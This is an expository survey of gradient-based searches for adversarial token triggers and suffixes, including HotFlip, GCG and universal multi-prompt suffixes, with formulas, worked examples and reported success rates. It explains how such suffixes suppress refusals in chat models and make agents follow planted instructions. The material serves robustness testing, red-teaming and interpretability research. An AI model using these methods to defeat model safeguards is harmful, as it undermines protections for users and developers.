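# Multi-prompt gradient methods for discrete adversarial attacks on language models

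## Adversarial token strings and how gradients are used to find them

Multi-prompt gradient methods search for one short string of tokens that changes a language model's output across many different inputs. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model divides text. Researchers call such a string a trigger, or a suffix when it follows the user's text. In *TROPT*, an open-source library of such searches, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) treat attacks on chatbots, the poisoning of search results and the recovery of image prompts as one algorithmic problem, which is to choose from a finite set the string that minimizes a measurable loss.

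People run these searches to attack models, to test their robustness and to interpret them. An attacker looks for a string that suppresses a refusal or changes a classifier's prediction. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues argued that a trigger that works on any input is a greater threat than one that works on a single input, because once one person has computed it, anyone can use it without access to the model.

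A developer can run the same search on their own model and train on the results. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, swapped single characters in news articles until a topic classifier mislabelled them, then added such articles to the training data. The attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the error on clean articles fell from 8.27% to 7.65%. They still considered the retrained model's error too high, and attributed this mainly to using a stronger search in testing than in training.

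Interpretability researchers use the search to learn what a model has already picked up. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, looked for triggers that turn a film review into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, so that the word the model puts in the blank gives the review's sentiment. Without further training, RoBERTa, a pretrained model with 355 million parameters, classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly with the trigger they found and 85.2% with a prompt they wrote by hand. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, search for text that most strongly activates a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to find out what that direction represents. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, class adversarial examples as explanations of a single prediction, because each pairs an input with a near-copy on which the prediction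 changes. Wallace and colleagues argued that a trigger that works on every input is more informative than an example for a single input, since it reflects a pattern in the model's behaviour as a whole.

### Tokens, embeddings and the loss

A language model has a fixed vocabulary $V$ of tokens. It represents each token $v$ by an embedding $e_v$, which is a list of numbers. From the embeddings of the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Every operation after the embedding lookup is differentiable, so gradients can be computed with respect to the embeddings.

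Take a harmless goal as the running example: a suffix that makes a chat model answer English questions in German. The context, meaning the text around the trigger, is the question "What is the capital of Peru?" The suffix $t$ comes after it, and the target output $y$ is "Die Hauptstadt von Peru ist". The loss is the negative log-probability of the target:

$$L(t) = -\log p(y \mid \text{context}, t) = -\sum_{m} \log p(y_m \mid \text{context}, t, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

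If the target has six tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 4.16. If each probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.63. The search has to lower the loss by changing only $t$.

The target covers only the opening of the reply, because a reply that begins in German will most likely continue in German. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the same idea, targeting an affirmative opening to requests that a model would normally refuse. They also made the target repeat the request, because with only the first word as the target, a suffix could lower the loss by getting the model to ignore the question and do something easier. In the German example, the words "Hauptstadt von Peru" in the target tie the reply to the question.

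Computing the gradient of this loss requires white-box access, which means having the model's weights and being able to run calculations backwards through them. This limits the direct method to open models and to developers testing their own. To attack a closed model using gradients, a searcher has to find a trigger on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one. Other searches use no gradients and only query the closed model. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran a random search of this kind against an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into vectors for use in search engines, and the passages they planted reached the top ten results for most queries not used in the search.

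### Why ordinary gradient descent fails on tokens

Gradient descent adjusts each number in a set slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This works well for images because pixels remain valid after small changes. It is harder to apply to text because a slightly changed token embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token. An attacker can optimize the embeddings anyway and round them to the nearest real tokens at the end, but the rounding may undo the entire reduction in loss.

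For the German target, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares a search over real tokens with a "soft" suffix of 20 freely adjustable vectors. Both aim at the same pattern of internal activations, a different objective from the target-text loss above. The soft suffix produced German replies to 96.67% of 30 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 93.33% on Qwen3-1.7B, better than the token search managed. So a good solution existed in the continuous space, and the difficulty was finding a comparable one made of real tokens. Nobody can type a soft suffix into a chat window, however, so an attacker limited to chat input still needs real tokens.

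Methods that search over a continuous relaxation of the prompt and then convert the result back to tokens have done badly on chat models. Zou and colleagues tested two: PEZ, which adjusts embeddings by gradient and projects them onto real tokens, and GBDA, which adjusts a probability distribution over tokens. They tried to make a model output each of 100 strings from a benchmark of harmful text exactly. Neither method succeeded on any string with either Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open chat models from 2023. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, suggest that this is probably because very large models magnify the difference between a discrete choice and its continuous relaxation. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four newer models, the largest of them Gemma 4 with 26 billion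 parameters, PEZ and GBDA still ranked in the lower part of the table.

Testing every possible string is impractical because a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ possible values. Even testing only the strings that differ from the current suffix in one token would take about 640,000 runs of the model.

### The HotFlip estimate

The way out is to leave the tokens where they are and use the gradient only to guess which replacement would help. Let $t_j$ be the token at position $j$ of the trigger, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's embedding. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss as if it were flat and tilted, like a sloping board, around the current embedding. Moving from $e_{t_j}$ to the embedding $e_v$ of another token then changes the loss by approximately

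$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_{t_j})^\top g_j$$

This is the HotFlip estimate, in the form that Wallace and colleagues used. A large negative value marks a promising replacement.

Ebrahimi and colleagues derived it in a different notation, and the two agree. Write the token at position $j$ as a one-hot vector $x_j$, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, all zero except for a 1 at the current token. If the matrix $W$ holds the embeddings as its rows, looking up a token's embedding is the same as computing $W^\top x_j$. Looking up a row is not differentiable, but the multiplication is. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to $x_j$ is $W g_j$, whose entry for token $v$ is

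$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{j,v}} = e_v^\top g_j$$

Replacing the current token with $v$ adds a vector with $-1$ at the current token and $+1$ at $v$ to the one-hot vector. The estimated change is therefore the one-hot gradient's entry for $v$ minus its entry for the current token, which again equals $(e_v - e_{t_j})^\top g_j$. The subtracted entry is the same for every $v$ at a given position, so a search that only ranks replacements at that position can skip the subtraction and rank them by their gradient entries.

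As a made-up example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, the current token is "tea" at $(1, 0)$, and the gradient there is $(0.5, -1)$. For "bitte" at $(0, 1)$, the step is $(-1, 1)$ and the estimate is $-0.5 - 1 = -1.5$. For "river" at $(5, 4)$, the step is $(4, 4)$ and the estimate is $2 - 4 = -2$. The one-hot entries for the three tokens are $0.5$, $-1$ and $-1.5$, and subtracting the entry for "tea" from the other two gives the same estimates.

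One forward and one backward pass through the model yield these scores for every token at every position. Wallace and colleagues found that the extra multiplications needed to score the whole vocabulary took less computation than a forward pass in all the models they considered. The method of Ebrahimi and colleagues needs a number of passes proportional to $br$ to choose $r$ changes while keeping the $b$ best partial solutions at each stage. Evaluating every possible change exactly would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to raise the loss on the correct label, so they picked the largest positive estimate, whereas a trigger search picks the most negative one to lower the loss on a chosen target.

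### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, and most later work compares itself with it. It starts from a placeholder suffix and repeats the following step:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the context with the current suffix, and compute the one-hot gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
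3. Build $B$ candidates. Each one copies the current suffix and replaces a single token, with the position drawn at random and the new token drawn at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Compute the true loss of every candidate with a forward pass, and take the candidate with the lowest loss as the new suffix.

Computing the true loss in this way is called verification. In the original experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, $k$ was 256 and $B$ was 512. A vocabulary of 32,000 would allow 640,000 single-token changes to such a suffix. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and each step verifies at most a tenth of those. The algorithm as published accepts the best candidate in the batch even when the current suffix has a lower loss, so the loss can go up between steps.

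AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020) picks one position in advance, shortlists $k$ tokens for it and tests them all, whereas GCG spreads the same number of forward passes over all positions. On the exact-string task, GCG succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt likely does worse because it wastes a whole step whenever the chosen position has no good replacement. The gap depends on how hard the task is, though. When any compliant reply to a single request counted as success, AutoPrompt scored 95% and GCG 99% on Vicuna-7B.

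Both are still local searches that change one token at a time. Madsen and colleagues note that such a greedy search cannot find combinations like a double negative, where neither word helps without the other. Cardoso and colleagues ran into the same limit when they applied GCG to directions inside a model. The starting string strongly affected whether the search found a good solution, and parallel runs often ended with very different losses.

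### Why the candidates need verification

The estimate holds for small moves in embedding space, but replacing a token is a large one. In the made-up case above, "river" scores better than "bitte" only because it lies four times as far from "tea", even though its direction is a poor match for the downhill direction. The further away a token lies, the less reliably the local slope predicts the loss there. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies this as a basic flaw in GCG's ranking, since the dot product mixes up how well a step is aligned with the gradient and how long the step is.

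*Faster-GCG* (2024) compares the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with their ranking by actual loss. Across 640 samples taken during the search, agreement between the two was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Adding a penalty for distant tokens raised it to 0.285, which fits the explanation that the gradient is less accurate over longer steps, but the ranking was still far from reliable.

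Always picking the token the gradient ranks first would be almost the same as picking at random. The search therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate tokens, then chooses among them by computing their true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a learned prediction of the gradient, which can be inexact because it too only shortlists candidates.

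Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods under the same cap on computation and ranked them by the lowest loss they reached. PAL, a variant of GCG, had the best average rank, about 3, while GCG itself averaged about 4.5. RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, averaged about 5. Since RAL roughly matched GCG without using any gradient information, a good part of GCG's strength must come from sampling many candidates and verifying them. The gradient still helps, because PAL and RAL differ only in the gradient, and the gap of about two ranks between them is larger than the 1.48 needed for statistical significance.

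### From one context to many

Everything so far concerns a single context, and nothing in the loss for a single context discourages a suffix that depends on the particular words in it. A suffix tuned on the question about Peru could raise the probability of "Die Hauptstadt von Peru ist" through tokens that have to do with capitals or South America, and then do nothing for a question about boiling eggs. The searcher wants a universal trigger, one that works across many contexts on the model, including contexts outside the search. The objective therefore takes in several contexts at once. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's formulation, the search looks for

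$$t^* = \arg\min_{t} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M(p_i, t, s_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $p_i$ and $s_i$ are the text before and after the trigger in context $i$, and $y_i$ is the target for that context. The trigger $t$ is the only term that all contexts share. For a suffix, $p_i$ is the user's question. For a trigger hidden in the middle of a web page, there is text on both sides. In the running example each question has its own German opening as its target, so the only thing the targets have in common is the behaviour that the searcher is after.

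The HotFlip estimate carries over with no new mathematics, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If $g_j^{(i)}$ is the gradient at trigger position $j$ in context $i$, the estimated change in the total loss is

$$(e_v - e_{t_j})^\top \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_j^{(i)}$$

This sum, or average, is the aggregated gradient. A token scores well if its estimated effect is good on balance across the contexts, even if it does harm in a few. Wallace and colleagues average over a batch of texts, while Zou and colleagues sum over a set of requests that grows during the search. Verifying a candidate requires combining its true losses in the same way, so each extra context adds a forward pass per candidate.

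A low total loss on $N$ contexts does not yet make a trigger universal, any more than a good mark on questions seen beforehand makes a good student. Researchers measure universality by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested contexts in which the trigger produces the intended behaviour. They compute it separately for the contexts used in the search and for held-out contexts, which the search never touched. Overfitting is the gap between the two:

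$$\text{overfitting} = \text{ASR}_{\text{training}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{held-out}}$$

With one training prompt, the training attack success rate (ASR) can only be 0% or 100%. If a suffix makes the model answer in German on the Peru question and on 30 of 100 new questions, its ASR is 100% in training but 30% on new questions, so it has overfitted to its one prompt by 70 percentage points.

Zou and colleagues trained a suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 88% of the training requests and 84% of the held-out ones. A single training request accounts for four percentage points, so this gap hardly differs from no gap at all. The gap also means little without the success rates themselves. In the same experiment, PEZ succeeded on 0% of the training requests and 1% of the held-out ones, so it showed no overfitting only because it had failed to fit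 the training requests at all.

Held-out contexts no longer give an unbiased test if the researcher also uses them to choose among triggers. Shin and colleagues guarded against this by using one batch to compute the gradient, another to score the candidates, a development set to pick the best trigger of the run, and a test set only for the final figures. Even a clean test set covers only the kind of context it was drawn from, so a suffix that works on English trivia questions may still fail on long documents or computer code.

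The definition of success also varies. It is fairly plain for German replies. For refusals, Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the request, which sometimes took human judgement to decide. Zhao and colleagues counted any reply that contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. They called this rule imperfect, and it would let a meaningless answer pass. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a trained grading model to score each reply. For GCG on individual requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 56% success and Zhao and colleagues 69%, both on the first 100 requests of the same benchmark. That difference, whatever its cause, is larger than many of the improvements reported in this field, which is a reason to compare success rates within a study and seldom between studies.

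## The 2019 universal triggers: one gradient averaged over a batch of texts

Image researchers found in 2017 that one fixed pattern of small changes could fool a classifier on most pictures. Two years later, Wallace and colleagues looked for the equivalent in text, and later multi-prompt methods build on their loop. Their success rates are now only of historical interest because the models they attacked were so small. These were networks that each did one task, and GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, in versions with 117 million and 345 million parameters. Even the larger version has about a seventy-fifth as many parameters as the Gemma 4 model in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison. Wallace and colleagues ran everything on a single consumer graphics card, and most experiments took a few minutes.

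### The search loop

The objective is the one given above for many contexts, with an average in place of the sum. The searcher fixes the trigger's length in advance, fills it with a neutral word such as "the", and repeats these steps:

1. Attach the current trigger to every text in a batch, run the model forward and backward, and average the loss gradient over the batch at each trigger position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the lowest HotFlip estimate under the averaged gradient.
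3. At the leftmost position, try every shortlisted token, compute the true loss of each resulting trigger on the current batch, and keep the $b$ best triggers.
4. Move one position to the right, try that position's $k$ tokens in each of the $b$ surviving triggers, and again keep the $b$ best. After the last position, the best trigger goes on to the next round.

Keeping several partial solutions in this way is called beam search. One sweep of this search can change the whole trigger, whereas GCG changes one token per step. For question answering, Wallace and colleagues used $k = 20$ and $b = 5$, which gives up to 100 triggers to verify on every text in the batch at each position.

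Averaging changes how tokens rank. Suppose a batch holds three film reviews. Token A has estimated loss changes of $-4$, $+1$ and $+1$, and token B has $-1$ on each. A search on the first review alone would rank A first, but over the batch A averages about $-0.67$ and B averages $-1$, so B ranks first.

Testing more than one candidate per position greatly improved results on sentiment classification, as one would expect if the gradient's first choice is unreliable. A wider beam hardly helped there, but it helped considerably on question answering, where the triggers are longer and their words may have to work in combination. Wallace and colleagues also tried moving each embedding a small step along the gradient and rounding it to the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly than using the HotFlip estimate.

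### Sentiment and inference

The sentiment experiments used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and a recurrent network that classified 86.4% of them correctly. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from the triggers because an unrestricted search would find words like "amazing", and making a bad review look good with such words would prove nothing. They searched for triggers on the development set and measured their effect on the test set, so the figures come from held-out reviews.

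Putting a three-word trigger in front of positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another three-word trigger cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. On positive reviews, it was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger. The triggers were mostly odd strings of unrelated words. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) later used a text-generating network to find triggers that read more like English.

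Wallace and colleagues also attacked a sentiment model that uses ELMo, which computes a word's embedding from its context. ELMo has no fixed table of word embeddings to search, so they optimised characters. One nonsense word of four characters cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and another cut accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, "A man plays guitar on stage" entails "A person is making music". The attack on models trained for this task used the SNLI dataset and put a single word in front of the hypothesis. The search for that word averaged gradients over two models, ESIM and DA, as well as over texts. A third model was held out to test transfer.

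The best word for entailment pairs cut ESIM's accuracy on them from 89.49% to 0.03% and made DA label 99.43% of them as contradictions. Averaged over the five best words, the third model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell by 90.3 percentage points, slightly more than that of either model used in the search. Accuracy fell by 64 to 81 points on neutral pairs, depending on the model, but by only 8 to 19 points on contradictions.

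### Question answering

In question answering, the model reads a paragraph and marks the span of words that answers a question. Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to give the same false answer to every question of a given type, such as "new york" for every "where" question. They put that answer inside the trigger and optimised only the words around it. They searched using 2,000 examples from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, and counted an attack as successful only when the model's answer matched the target exactly.

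The table gives success rates, in percent, on BiDAF, the attacked model. The last column is for triggers optimised on two copies of BiDAF trained from different random seeds.

| Question type | False answer alone | Trigger from one model | Trigger from two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 48.3 | 34.4 |
| When | 28.6 | 44.0 | 39.4 |
| Where | 16.9 | 46.7 | 42.9 |

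The words surrounding the answer clearly account for much of the trigger's effect. They also work with other answers. When "los angeles" replaced "new york" and nothing else changed, the success rate was 49.2%.

Averaging over two models lowered success on BiDAF somewhat but usually improved transfer. Across the "who", "when" and "where" triggers and three models outside the search, success rose in seven of nine cases and fell in two. The "where" trigger gained most, rising from 5.9% to 30.7% on a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings. The triggers still overfitted to the models in the search. Removing any word from a trigger lowered its success on BiDAF, yet a shortened "why" trigger succeeded on 72.9% of questions on the ELMo version, compared with 49.7% for the full trigger.

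### Text generation

For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues targeted a kind of content, racist text, rather than a label. They optimised six tokens to raise the probability of such text, first using tweets both as target outputs and as user input. They later found that thirty target statements they wrote themselves gave similar results with no user input. That version averages the gradient over the target outputs, with a single, empty context for the trigger.

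They labelled 100 outputs from the smaller GPT-2 and found 63% explicitly racist. For the larger GPT-2, which they had not used in the search, 58% were. One of the six tokens names a racial group, but that token alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of outputs. The evidence for universality is weaker here than in the other tasks, because the labelled outputs followed the trigger alone. For triggers combined with user input, they gave individual examples but no success rate. The published breakdown of labels for the smaller model adds up to 110%, so either at least one figure is wrong or the categories overlap.

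### What the triggers revealed about the datasets

If adding the same word makes a model label almost every entailment pair as a contradiction, the model must be responding mostly to that word, because the premises and hypotheses all differ.

Wallace and colleagues traced this reaction to the training data. Earlier researchers had found that certain words in SNLI hypotheses go with certain labels, whatever the premise. Such accidental regularities are called dataset artefacts. A standard measure of them is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

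$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{class})}$$

Suppose 1% of hypotheses contain a word, a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, and 0.9% are contradictions containing the word. The fraction is then 2.7, so the word occurs in contradictions 2.7 times as often as it would by chance.

Ten trigger words that pushed predictions towards contradiction all ranked above the 97th percentile by PMI with that label, and the best trigger had the highest PMI of all words. Words with high PMI also worked as triggers without any search. Wallace and colleagues put each of three of the words with the highest PMI for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses, and DA's accuracy fell from about 89% to between 1.5% and 3.8%.

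Triggers rarely changed a prediction from another label to entailment, and the words the search found for this purpose ranked anywhere from the 22nd percentile to the top. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. A fixed trigger cannot add to this overlap, because the words it would need differ from one premise to the next. A universal search can therefore miss a shortcut that depends on how the trigger relates to the rest of the input.

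Word associations explain less in question answering. Wallace and colleagues built twenty triggers per question type out of words that often appear near answers of that type. For "where" questions, the best of them succeeded 19.9% of the time, barely more often than the false answer alone. But when they cut every question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions, because BiDAF was largely matching a type of answer to a type of question.

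A fall in accuracy overstates a model's errors if the trigger changes the correct answer. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) raised this objection in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, after attacking a fact-checking model that compares claims with evidence. Eight of their 18 best triggers were negation words, and a negation in front of a true claim can make "refuted" the right verdict. Triggers aimed at that verdict reduced the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on supported claims from 0.938 to 0.060. When Atanasova and colleagues also required the claim to keep its meaning, F1 fell only to 0.702. Several of the SNLI triggers are also negations, so near-zero accuracy on entailment pairs probably does not mean that the model was wrong on nearly all of them. The objection affects the artefact finding less, because some of the other triggers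 were animal names, which are not negations.

If a vocabulary is full of artefacts, a search should be able to find one with little help from a gradient. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a project report that builds on the 2019 code, compared the original method with drawing words at random and selecting among them by their true loss. When the goal was to turn entailment into contradiction, random selection cut accuracy from 91.0% to 0.6%, and the gradient search cut it to 0.1%. The gap was wider on negative film reviews, where random selection left accuracy at 20.3% and the gradient search left it at 9.3%. The report's sentiment triggers contain openly positive and negative words, which makes them easier to find than the 2019 ones.

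### Synthesised texts in place of real ones

If a trigger exploits cues that the model has already learned, the texts in the batch might not have to be real. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *MINIMAL* by generating the batch from the model itself. They started with a row of filler words and replaced them, using the same first-order estimate, until the model was as confident as possible that the text belonged to a chosen class. They called the resulting texts class impressions. Those for positive reviews were ungrammatical strings of praise words, and those for SNLI were pairs of word lists with no obvious meaning. By varying the length and the starting words, they produced 300 impressions for sentiment and 400 for SNLI, in place of 900 and 9,000 real texts. They then ran the 2019 search on the impressions and tested the triggers on real examples.

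The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the attack, using the best trigger from each kind of text. The SNLI figures are for ESIM.

| Class under attack | Before | Trigger from real texts | Trigger from synthesised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 93.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Negative reviews | 80.3 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| SNLI entailment | 91 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SNLI neutral, towards contradiction | 88 | 12 | 12 |
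| SNLI contradiction, towards entailment | 79 | 64 | 66 |

The results are nearly identical, and so are some of the triggers. Both searches found the same best word for entailment and for neutral pairs, and two of the three words for positive reviews were the same. Singla and colleagues filtered their vocabulary with a sentiment lexicon, but the sentiment triggers still include plainly evaluative words, so their 9.6% does not show a stronger attack than the 29.1% of 2019.

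For these tasks, the search needed almost nothing beyond the model's weights. The result is narrow, because sentiment and SNLI both have single words that point strongly to a class, and an impression is largely made of such words. Singla and colleagues did not try question answering, where word associations had explained little. They also attacked ALBERT, a transformer trained to recognise paraphrases, and cut its accuracy from 95% to 45% on one class and from 80.9% to 61.6% on the other, but gave no figures for triggers from real texts. The method still needs white-box access.

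A batch of several hundred texts, synthesised or not, gives the search variety. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) removed most of that variety in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*. They averaged the gradient over ten slightly altered copies of one real text's embeddings. One version of the method added random noise to the embeddings, and another scaled them towards zero by varying amounts. Across 36 small classifiers, the better of the two versions usually reached at least half the success rate of the batch method, and often matched it.

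The exceptions were convolutional networks, which classify a text by short runs of neighbouring words. On five of them, the batch method succeeded 91% to 100% of the time and the noisy copies 0%. Scaled copies came close to the batch method on three of the five, but reached only 37% on another and 0% on the last. One text was therefore often enough, but less reliable than a batch for finding a universal trigger. The comparison is least informative for the nine classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained transformer and the model in the study most similar to today's, because even the batch method never exceeded 43% on them.

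## The 2023 universal suffix: summed gradients and prompts added one at a time

Wallace and colleagues had searched for shared triggers mainly on classifiers and question-answering models, while Zou and colleagues used chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Their multi-prompt search, published as Algorithm 2, is GCG with a sum over prompts in place of a single prompt. Unlike the 2019 search, it scales each prompt's gradient before summing the gradients and adds the prompts one at a time.

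### How Algorithm 2 works

The searcher prepares an ordered list of prompts, a target opening for each of them, and a placeholder suffix. At first only the first prompt is active. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Compute the one-hot gradient for the current suffix separately on every active prompt.
2. Scale each prompt's gradient to unit norm and add the gradients together.
3. Use the sum to shortlist tokens and build candidates, as in GCG.
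4. Compute the true loss of every candidate on every active prompt, and take the candidate with the lowest summed loss as the new suffix.
5. If the new suffix succeeds on all active prompts, activate the next prompt on the list.

In the German example, the search would start with only the question about Peru. Once the reply opens with "Die Hauptstadt von Peru ist", the search adds a question about boiling eggs, with its own German target. From then on, a new token has to lower the sum of the two losses. If a swap improves the reply about eggs but spoils the one about Peru, the search doesn't add a third question until both replies are in German again. It never drops a prompt or resets the suffix to the placeholder.

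The length of the list is therefore only an upper limit on the number of prompts used to optimize the suffix. A search that gets stuck on the fifth of 25 prompts has used only five, and a single prompt that the model strongly resists can stop the search from adding any later ones.

### A worked example with three prompts

The table gives made-up predictions of how much the loss would fall if token A, B, C or D replaced one token of the suffix. Each number is the gradient-based estimate of the change in loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

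| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum with prompt 1 multiplied by five | 26 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| Sum after scaling each row to unit norm | −0.14 | 1.47 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

A search on prompt 1 alone would pick A, which makes the attack worse on the other two prompts. Summing the gradients over all three prompts leads the search to pick B, although B is not clearly the best choice for any single prompt.

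Now suppose that the gradient for prompt 1 is five times as large. This can have little to do with the tokens being compared. For example, a longer target can make the gradient larger because the loss adds one term for every target token. Prompt 1 then outweighs the other two, so summing the gradients selects A again.

Scaling to unit norm removes this effect. It divides each row by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the first row by five also multiplies its length, $\sqrt{46} \approx 6.78$, by five, so the factor cancels and B comes first again. Zou and colleagues call this clipping, a term that often means shortening only vectors longer than 1. All three rows here are longer than 1, so both procedures give the same result.

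The scaling only affects which tokens reach the shortlist, because step 4 adds up the unscaled losses. Suppose the predictions in the table were exact, prompt 1 again counted five times, and both A and B were on the shortlist. The candidate with A would lower the summed loss by 26 and the one with B by 19, so the search would choose A. Scaling makes the search more likely to test B, but a prompt with a large loss can still dominate the final choice.

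Zou and colleagues did not report how much the scaling contributed. It can matter only as much as the shortlist does, which varies by task. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to make software agents follow instructions planted in the data they read. On one small model, about 25% of attacks succeeded with gradient shortlists and about 33% with random ones.

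### Whether to add prompts gradually

Zou and colleagues added each prompt only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones, because they found that this gave better results than optimising for all the prompts from the start. They published no figures for this comparison and did not explain the difference.

One plausible explanation is that the placeholder works on none of the prompts, so 25 gradients computed from it may have few helpful tokens in common. A single prompt is easier to solve, and a suffix that solves it may be partway to solving the next. The early steps also take less compute, since they verify candidates on only a few prompts.

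Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, compared the two schedules on a different task. They gave chat models passages containing a false statement, such as that the BBC develops macOS, and kept only cases where the model rejected the statement and answered from its own knowledge. They then searched for a 20-token suffix that, when added to the passage, made the model answer from the passage instead. To find a shared suffix, they used 20 passages, summed the gradients over the active ones, and tested the suffix on passages not used in the search.

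| Model | Passages added gradually | All passages from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 81.9% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 80.0% | 90.8% |

Here the gradual schedule made almost no difference on Llama and did worse on the other two models. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the rule for when to add a new passage. Their search counted a passage as solved only when the model's most likely next token was the first token of the planted answer. A reply that gave the planted answer in a longer sentence failed this check, which delayed adding the next passage even though the suffix had already solved the current one. A looser check could add passages too early by counting replies that only look like successes.

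These results come from single runs. When Ho and colleagues repeated the search for individual passages with other random seeds, the success rate changed by at most two percentage points. They did not repeat the search for a shared suffix, which may vary more. The task also differs from overcoming refusals. A suffix optimised for a single passage worked at least 97.8% of the time on all three models, so there was less need to start with one passage and add others gradually. Adding prompts one at a time may help more when even a single prompt is hard.

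Their results also show that the summed loss is a poor predictor of success when comparing models. On Gemma the training loss levelled off about a hundred times higher than on Llama, but the suffix still worked on 90.8% of new passages.

The summed gradient remains in use for harmless purposes. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* uses it to find suffixes that steer a model's behaviour, and adds a step halfway through the search in which a larger model rewrites the suffix as readable text of the same length. The search then continues from the rewritten version.

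### Results on a single model

Zou and colleagues ran their test with 25 training and 100 held-out requests on both Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using both GCG and AutoPrompt. The table shows success rates in percent. The first column of figures is for suffixes optimised separately for each of 100 requests.

| Model and search | Separate suffixes | Shared suffix, 25 training requests | Shared suffix, 100 held-out requests |
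|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 56 | 88 | 84 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 45 | 36 | 35 |

Vicuna-7B was so easy to attack that results on it hardly distinguish the methods, but on Llama-2-7B-Chat AutoPrompt's success rate was 35% and GCG's was 84%. Both used the same multi-prompt procedure, so the gap comes from how the two searches choose the position to change, or from chance.

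The held-out requests came from the same benchmark as the training requests, and some were probably very similar to them. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that 25 of the benchmark's roughly 500 requests contain the word "bomb".

On Llama-2, the shared suffix succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, while separate suffixes succeeded 56% of the time. This is odd, because each separate suffix had to work on only one request. Zou and colleagues did not investigate the difference, which has several possible explanations.

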